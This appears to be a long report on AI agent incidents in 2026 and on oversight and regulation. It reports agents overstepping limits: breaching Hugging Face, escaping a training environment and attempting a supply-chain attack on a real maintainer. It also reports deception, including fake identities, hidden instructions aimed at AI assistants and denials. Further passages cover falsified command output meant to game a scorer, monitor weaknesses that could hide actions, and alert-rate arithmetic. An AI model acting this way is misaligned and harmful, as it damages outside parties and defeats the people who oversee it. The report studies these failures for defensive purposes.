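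The late discovery probably made little difference to Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself, but it harmed OpenAI. OpenAI kept running ExploitGym for almost a week after the attack. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found signing keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control.

### How long operators took to notice and to tell

In several cases in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, an AI laboratory's own agents entered or probed other people's systems without permission. The table compares how long the people concerned took to find out. A dash marks an unconfirmed date.

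| Incident | Action | Operator discovers it | Victim hears from operator | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use leaked Hugging Face credentials during training | 13 and 26 May | Saw related activity in late May | – | August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had found the intrusion itself | 21 July |
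| OpenAI agents on US Education Department and SEC websites | Summer | – | – | 25 September |
| OpenAI research model escapes a training environment | 20 September | Probably 20 September | – | By 27 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Google's test incident | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's test incident | – | – | – | – |

The Australian government received notice 12 weeks after the agents' activity on the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The operator learned of the activity in August, so 10 to 40 days of the delay came after it knew, and better detection would not have shortened that part. A company can send a short warning the day it finds out and explain the details later, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Early notice is especially important when an agent has obtained a password or key, because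 the password or key keeps working until its owner cancels it.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's three breaches occurred during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest happened in April, so about three months or more passed before the public learned of it. Google and Meta also had incidents during tests, and the next section covers one at the UK AI Security Institute.

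The incidents on US government websites were less serious than the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents found developers' keys for Education Department data but gathered only public information. On the SEC's site, they collected public information and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

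The table covers only a small part of the total. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It found cases in a broad review of past activity that began after the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that many operators will learn about such cases only if they search their old records, and a laboratory that has reported no incidents may not have looked.

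### Logs, automatic review, alerts and people

Monitoring starts with logs of what each agent does, which are reliable only if the agents cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had replaced the real output of a command with a false one. These were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes. OpenAI, however, reported that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts conflict unless those monitors use a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

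Since nobody can read everything thousands of agents do, software has to review the logs first. OpenAI is expanding its use of models that examine both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. The agents in this case wrote openly about cheating, so their chains of thought were unusually informative. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection after studying this very attack, and the independent investigation did not cover its claim. Such a monitor would also be less effective against an agent that left its plans out of its chain of thought.

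Hugging Face's experience suggests that automatic review can work. Its software used a language model to sort security signals and detected the intrusion by connecting several of them. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models it first tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It had to run GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. Defenders therefore need to have a model ready that will accept this kind of work before an attack begins.

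When the software finds something suspicious, it has to alert a person who can respond. The Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday. The company later improved its system so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which implies that alerts had not always reached someone that quickly.

The final step is deciding what to do, and OpenAI failed at this step on 27 June. Its software raised an alert and staff correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. More sensitive software would not have corrected that decision. Staff may have found the activity less alarming because it came from a cyber test, in which agents are supposed to attack things.

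OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under these targets, they would have about an hour to act, compared with the five and a half hours they took from the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

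### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

If staff must stop when in doubt, software that raises too many false alarms will cause many needless stops. Suppose a laboratory's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch about ten harmful actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 will identify a harmful action.

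If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the laboratory needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If they fail to clear 5% of the false alarms within half an hour, the rule requires 50 unnecessary pauses a day. Staff who see 99 false alarms for every real one may also develop something like approval fatigue.

The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are right |
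|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless actions | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| A second detector checks every alert, keeping 99% of real ones and 1% of false ones | 10 | 10 | About 50% |
| 10,000 of the million actions are harmful | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

The second detector helps so much only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

The last row is closer to the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents acted together. A detector that is almost useless for finding one harmful action among 100,000 can still be very good at noticing a large attack, because the number of alerts rises from about 1,000 a day to almost 11,000. Staff can see this increase before checking any alerts. The software should therefore also group alerts by test and by type of agent, so that one person can examine a pattern instead of thousands of separate actions.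 The main weakness is that the first agent to leave a message on 8 July would have produced only a few alerts among the false ones, and the attack was easiest to stop then, before other agents had joined.

### Wider monitoring and two training pauses

OpenAI aims for its chain-of-thought monitoring to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. Before the attack, it monitored agents that write code for its staff more closely than research tests. Wider coverage would probably have revealed the message board on 8 July, giving staff more than two days to act, but this would have helped only if they had taken the alert more seriously than the one on 27 June.

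The new monitoring has also had problems. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

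OpenAI has also paused training twice. It shut down the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It said it had used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run started on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation's computing alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

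Reports disagree about why OpenAI paused training a second time. Condon linked the pause to the incidents on government websites, because OpenAI announced it a few hours after disclosing them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked it to the escape on 20 September and reported that the company's kill switch had failed. TechSpot's explanation fits the dates better. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the pause had lasted 11 days when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so it must have started on about 20 September.

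Neither pause could have helped Hugging Face, because both came after the attack. Stopping the tests on 27 June might have prevented it, but only if OpenAI had used the time well. OpenAI stopped its cyber tests for about two days in early July and repaired the flaw it had found, but agents soon discovered another. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape before it resumed training. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI then made repairs. Having agents try to escape is a much better test than checking whether the last known flaw is gone, although it cannot show that no others remain.

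The reported kill switch failure shows why operators also need to test their stop mechanisms. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company. A laboratory could practise by starting harmless agents in several places, asking staff to stop them all, and measuring how long the last one takes to stop.

### Outside evaluators and official inquiries

Wijk and colleagues' investigation shows the value and limits of a short visit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they substantially revised their conclusions each time. They could not run the research model, question it or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's handling of the incident.

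METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not unique, but the count mixes minor and serious cases, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents performed.

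Embedded evaluators would go further, because they would work inside a laboratory continuously instead of arriving after an incident. ANI reported that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting them, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. How useful the evaluators are will depend on what they can see and whom they can contact. An evaluator who saw the alert on 27 June, instead of learning of it too late from a monthly summary, might have questioned the decision to continue. The evaluator would have had less reason than OpenAI's staff to worry about delaying the test.

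Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the agency's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

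An inquiry after the break-in could not have protected Hugging Face, but expecting one might have made OpenAI more cautious in June. Investigators with the power to demand records could now find out who decided to let the agents continue and fill in the dates missing from the table, including when each company received its first alert.

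## How often agents exceed their instructions: the UK tests

Unlike METR's list of 44 cases, tests can show how often agents exceed their authorised scope, because testers record every run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several such rates, including one from a July 2026 test that went wrong.

### 122 runs in July 2026

The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for agents to break into. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as OpenAI had done in its own tests. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they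 could use the internet.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because AISI ran Mythos 5 more often and most of the actions came from one agent's long effort.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
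|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The intervals are the ranges of true rates consistent with the results, assuming the runs were independent. On the same assumption, results for two models with equal true rates would differ this much only about 2% of the time, so Mythos 5 was probably more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to act out of scope in this test.

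But the runs were not fully independent, so the uncertainty is wider than the table shows. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its GitHub login details in public for other agents to find, and later wrote instructions for working together. Agents in later runs used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's one case involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left behind, so Sol might have had no cases if AISI had tested it alone.

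AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned actions on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The actions had begun as early as 25 July, so detecting them took much longer than stopping them. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

### The maintainer who refused the code

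In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it mistook for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target is expected to use. The agent submitted malware to the project, disguised as a routine fix.

The change needed approval from one of the project's two maintainers, the people responsible for its code. The agent emailed both under invented identities and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. Another GitHub user, who suspected malware, ran the code in an isolated environment and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then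 replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This review worked for fairly ordinary reasons. The maintainer had no part in the agent's task and gained nothing from its success. The maintainer also had time, since the whole episode took 34.5 hours according to the timeline that Willison reprints from AISI's technical paper. And the maintainer could safely refuse, because the software carries on as before if nobody accepts a change. A remote worker responding to a car stopped in a junction doesn't have that much time, and waiting does harm there.

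The stranger's caution also mattered, because they ran the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, and a less careful user might have given it access to an ordinary computer. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

This kind of vigilance would be less reliable against many such attempts. If maintainers catch 99% of malicious changes and judge independently, agents that submit one to each of 100 projects have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Maintainers are often unpaid volunteers, and a flood of submissions would leave them less time for each and encourage approval fatigue. If they pass the work to AI assistants, hidden instructions like the ones in the bug report are more likely to work.

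Attackers can also get past reviewers by being patient. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux, inserted a back door after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the maintainer to accept help. An agent could keep up that effort on hundreds of projects at once. Projects can protect themselves by counting only approvals from people with an established role, so that praise from a new account has no effect, and by first running every stranger's code in isolation.

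### Why 8% is not the everyday rate

The 8% figure comes from seven particular models attempting a very hard hacking task, under conditions that made out-of-scope actions possible and tempting. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. As in the Hugging Face attack, an agent that could not succeed within the rules had a reason to break them. The mistake only partly explains the out-of-scope actions, since some agents with correct instructions also took them.

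Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions did give them the opportunity, but the five other models attacked no real targets in 44 runs. Some of those models may have been less capable, or there may have been too few runs to see an attack.

An agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets should exceed its instructions less often than AISI's agents did, because it usually has an easier task and no reason to break into anything. Its provider's classifiers will also normally be on, but cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking and would probably not flag a refund to the wrong customer or the cancellation of a stranger's gym class. Everyday agents may also have access to email accounts and money, which AISI's agents did not, and prompt injection can lead an agent to exceed its instructions even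 on an easy task. Few users read the full record afterwards, so many of these errors would never be counted.

The rate also depends on what testers count. A week before the incident, AISI published rates of cheating in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as trying to complete a task by breaking an explicit rule or acting out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios. Sol's figure is over four times its 3% in the July incident. The broader definition probably explains some of the gap, because an agent can cheat without touching the live internet. But the later test had only 35 runs, so chance could also explain it.

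Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, gave an agent a fictional target whose name matched a real web domain. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it, and it broke into the real website. Because the agent had permission to attack that name, testers might disagree about whether to blame the agent or the setup, though the intrusion is the same for the website's owner either way.

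### A simulation built to provoke the behaviour

AISI then built a test for this kind of attack, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run, with the cyber classifiers off. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated all the websites, computers and maintainers outside the test.

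The instructions named the networks that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. Creating a fake identity, trying to influence a maintainer and delivering malicious code to a project counted as effects outside that scope, but researching a maintainer or writing malicious code locally did not. The headline figures cover only the delivery of malicious code, which GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

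The five runs of each scenario are likely to resemble each other, which makes Astra's rate less certain. The 95% interval would be about 25% to 33% if all of its roughly 500 runs were independent. If runs of the same scenario always turned out the same way, AISI would in effect have only 100 observations, and the interval would be 21% to 39%. Astra's rate is well above Sol's in either case. Some runs ended while the agent was still struggling with a simulated sign-up check, so longer runs would probably have produced more attacks.

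Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early tests. When they added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Deployers should add this line too, because it takes almost no effort. However, it is still an instruction and not a hard limit, and 4 of 49 is compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from 3% to 19%.

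In the same ten scenarios, without the extra line, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. No person was there to give approval, so the software sent a standard message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. Anyone who leaves an agent running unattended could change the automatic reply to a refusal and also block the action in software.

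### What the developers answered

In a statement quoted by Shivam in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, Anthropic pointed out that the models' normal safeguards were off during the July test. OpenAI made the same point and promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers. Anthropic also worked with AISI on a longer investigation of Mythos 5.

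OpenAI's evidence on Astra conflicts with AISI's. Its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out AISI's findings, although the system card includes them.

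Both results can be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol on routine programming and worse on a security challenge it cannot otherwise solve. OpenAI's tasks are more relevant to a company that uses agents for routine programming, and AISI's to a company that uses agents to test its network. OpenAI also chose its tasks, ran the test and sells the model, which is a reason to treat its results with some caution.

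### When the model suspects a test

The main weakness of AISI's simulation is that Astra sometimes recognised it as one. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks, since an attack on an invented maintainer hurts nobody. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models which suspect a test of their alignment generally do not attack, which may partly explain why one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so well. The attack rate in a simulation can therefore be too high or too low, and testers cannot simply correct for the error.

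Järviniemi and colleagues also examined whether Mythos 5 had sincerely mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically summarises the record, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. This time, they simulated all the agent's tools.

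With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. One of the six was GPT-5.5, which had made no attacks in the September simulation, so a model that never attacks in one test may still attack from a different starting point.

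A deployer therefore learns little by asking a model whether it would respect a limit, and has to run tests in which the model can act. Reading the model's reasoning is not fully reliable either, because Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude also have such files. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

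### One in 10,000, five times a day

Suppose an agent in ordinary use exceeds its scope only once in 10,000 runs. A customer who starts 20 runs a day would see this about once every 500 days and might reasonably consider the agent dependable. A provider whose customers start 50,000 runs a day would average five cases a day, or 1,825 a year. If the cases were independent, only two or three days a year would pass without one.

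Tests of the usual size cannot detect a rate this low. After 500 runs without a single case, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, which would mean 300 cases a day for the same provider. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a case. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a successful run with one of OpenAI's models typically cost $168 in a later AISI test of network attacks. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. Routine tasks are much cheaper, so 30,000 runs would be practical for an agent that handles refunds.

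Controls outside the model can reduce the number of out-of-scope actions even when nobody can measure precisely how often agents attempt them. If hard limits stop 99 of every 100 such actions, five a day becomes one every 20 days. AISI blocked internet access in that later test, so the agent could not attack a real maintainer as long as the block worked. A setup error in that test gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended, so testers should check the limits before each run.

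### What a tester should publish

A deployer can use a rate only if the tester states what it counts and out of how many runs. The tester should report the rate for each model and separate harmless breaches, such as reading a forbidden file, from attempts to deceive or damage. Dividing the number of known incidents by whatever total is available can be very misleading. For example, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and the review found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. That is one in 2.3 million, but Claude was looking only for cases at least as severe as those four, and any it didn't recognise would have been missed.

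The tester should therefore also report how well its detection works. If the model grading the runs misses a fifth of the breaches, a measured rate of one in 10,000 means a true rate of one in 8,000. False alarms are just as important to report, because they can far outnumber real breaches when breaches are rare.

Deployers also need to know the test conditions: the exact instructions, the tools and permissions, the safeguards in force, the length of the runs, the share of tasks with no permitted solution, and how the tester chose the scenarios. AISI's ten most provocative scenarios are useful for comparing two sets of instructions, but the 26 attacks in 50 runs would be a poor estimate of the attack rate any business should expect. With these details, a deployer can find the conditions closest to its own and repeat the test with its own tools and limits.

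The figure applies only to the version tested, so a company that had relied on Sol's 6.3% would have needed a new test before switching to Astra. Publishing the scenarios would let others run that test, but developers could then train their models on them, and a good score would mean less. AISI could publish some scenarios and keep the rest private, as long as it uses the same private set for each new model.

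## What regulators ask of those who deploy agents

Test results can help a company choose an agent, but they don't settle who should approve its actions or who must be able to stop it. By October 2026, three official texts addressed those questions: a set of practices for financial firms, guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, and the European Union's AI Act. Only the AI Act is law, and its rules on human oversight do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the binding rules are mostly older laws, such as those on trading and payments, written without AI agents in mind.

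### Twelve practices for financial firms

The most detailed of the texts for banks and insurers is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Four of the 12 practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight concern how it manages each use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). All are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so a bank that ignores one may still have to explain why.

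Practice 10 of the FSB's draft covers human oversight, which the FSB calls meaningful only if the people responsible have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The common forms it lists include prior approval, supervision and kill switches. Less familiar forms include "human in command", where people decide how much freedom an agent has but don't review its individual actions, and "AI in the loop", where software monitors the agent and alerts people. A kill switch can turn everything off at once or hand the work back to staff in stages.

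The draft also has specific advice on agents that handle money. A firm could require one or two people to authorise transactions above a certain value, keep the agent from reaching payment systems directly, and record every transaction. It should give each agent its own identifier so the records show which one acted. The FSB also advises firms to watch which tools and databases an agent uses. An agent that opens more customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its scope before it does any visible harm.

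The final version is firmer about agents, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

| Subject | Draft, 10 June | Final text, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent must ask | Suggests approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use | More intensive human oversight is critical |
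| Comparison with staff | Adapt personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents do not reason like humans |

The change on triggers is the most useful in practice. A trigger works best as a condition that ordinary software can test, such as "the supplier's bank account changed in the last 30 days", because the payment system can then hold the payment whether or not the agent asks. An instruction to ask about "unusual" payments leaves the decision to the agent, which may not recognize its own mistake as unusual.

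### Why agents are no longer "synthetic employees"

Two industry groups had objected to the comparison with employees. UK Finance, which represents British banks, wanted the FSB to make clear that it was only an illustration. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, wanted the FSB to drop it and focus on what oversight requires, such as being able to trace an agent's actions (GFMA (2026)). The FSB removed the comparison, but the new wording is no less demanding for firms because it includes a warning that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

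Some controls designed for staff also suit agents. A new employee gets a personal login, access to only the systems the job requires, and a manager who answers for the work. A bank can treat an agent the same way without calling it an employee. But comparing agents to employees is misleading when a control depends on human motives or common sense. An employee who might lose their job has a reason to stop and ask before breaking into another company's server. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such reason, and many continued after writing that the attack was outside their task.

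An agent's abilities can also change faster than an employee's. Someone can change them in an afternoon by giving the agent a new tool or a different prompt, as the FSB points out in a passage of the final text reprinted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Suppose a bank approves an agent that reads invoices and later gives it a web browser. The agent can now log in to suppliers' websites, which nobody considered when the bank approved it. A bank should therefore review an agent's permissions whenever its tools or instructions change, not just once a year.

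One of the FSB's case studies, reported by DIGIT, shows why permissions matter. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This was one firm's test, with no figure for how often such attempts occurred, but the insurer found the problem before the agents had access to real customers' data.

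### What the industry and its critics wanted

GFMA broadly supported the draft but did not want the FSB to require human oversight of every use. For a tool that summarises internal documents, it argued, automated checks may work better than a person whose review of each summary adds nothing. This point is fair and fits the evidence on approval fatigue. GFMA also wanted regulators to judge oversight by whether it works in practice. It asked for more attention to monitoring agents after release, because approval beforehand cannot cover abilities that change later.

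It also asks each firm to decide which uses are "material" and so need stronger controls. This request is harder to assess. A single threshold in euros would suit neither a small savings bank nor a global one. But a firm that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it high, because reviews cost money every day and serious errors may be years apart. A supervisor could let firms set their own thresholds and still ask each one to state its threshold and the most it could lose from uses that fall below it.

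Firms may also lack information they need. GFMA points out that most of the large language models its members use come from a few suppliers, which do not share their training data or testing methods. It adds that even a bank may not have the bargaining power to demand more information. Each supplier has its own safety controls and logs, so a bank that uses three suppliers may need three monitoring systems.

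The American Bankers Association asked US banking agencies to use the practices as input to their own guidance. AI Standards Lab was more critical. It doubted whether, after AI had done the work for some time, firms would still have people who could oversee it or do the work by hand when it fails. It cited a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and finding growths is a different skill from checking invoices. Still, a bank can test for the same problem cheaply by having staff process a day's payments without the agent every few months.

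AI Standards Lab also wanted the FSB to consider whether supervisors, rather than individual firms, should watch for models behaving alike across many institutions. GFMA named herding and correlated failures as possible risks to the whole system. Only a supervisor with data from many banks can see that their agents are all selling, because each bank sees only its own.

### Advice from five countries' cyber agencies

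On 1 May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, according to CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance on the security of AI agents from these five countries, which have a long-standing intelligence alliance. The guidance is advisory and is meant for organisations that build agents as well as those that use them. The agencies had a practical reason to issue it, since organisations already use agents in critical infrastructure and defence, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*.

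A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* covers three of the kinds of risk the agencies describe. An agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, such as vulnerability to prompt injection. It also gives attackers more ways in, because they can target every tool, account and data source it uses. And it can weaken accountability, because if one agent passes a task to another, which then calls a third company's tool, investigators may struggle to establish who decided what.

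The Five Eyes agencies mainly advise organisations to build in security from the start and to deploy agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks. They also advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes their advice that, until testing methods and standards improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

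PAI Platform adds that the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice makes more sense as a starting point for gradual deployment than as a permanent ban on riskier uses. Read strictly, it would rule out an agent that pays suppliers or controls traffic signals. But according to Autokaam, the guidance includes an example of a procurement agent, so the agencies evidently know that companies are giving agents work that involves money. An organisation would still have to show that a riskier task is ready to be given to an agent.

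In December 2025, the same agencies and their German and Dutch counterparts had already published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and factory machines. Under the four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefit justifies those risks, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes in place.

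The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in such systems. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the network. An AI system connected this way can warn that a pump is about to fail but cannot turn the pump off. This limit suits advisory tools such as the FAA's, but it removes much of the reason for using an agent, because the agent cannot act on what it finds.

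### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what it produces. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops on an expressway.

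Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a company or public body that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

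The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that has a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that adjusts the pressure in a gas network would probably count.

The EU AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars, trains and drones to existing laws on approving those products. When the European Commission writes new AI rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. EU aviation safety law works in much the same way for AI in aircraft and air traffic management. Article 14 therefore does not directly require a stop button for a robotaxi's remote worker, although later vehicle rules may.

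The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The delay gives companies time to adapt and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. It also means a city can run an agent on its streets for more than a year before these duties begin.

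| Text | Status in October 2026 | Who should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | Advice | Financial firms |
| Five-country guidance on agents | Advice | Organisations that build or use agents |
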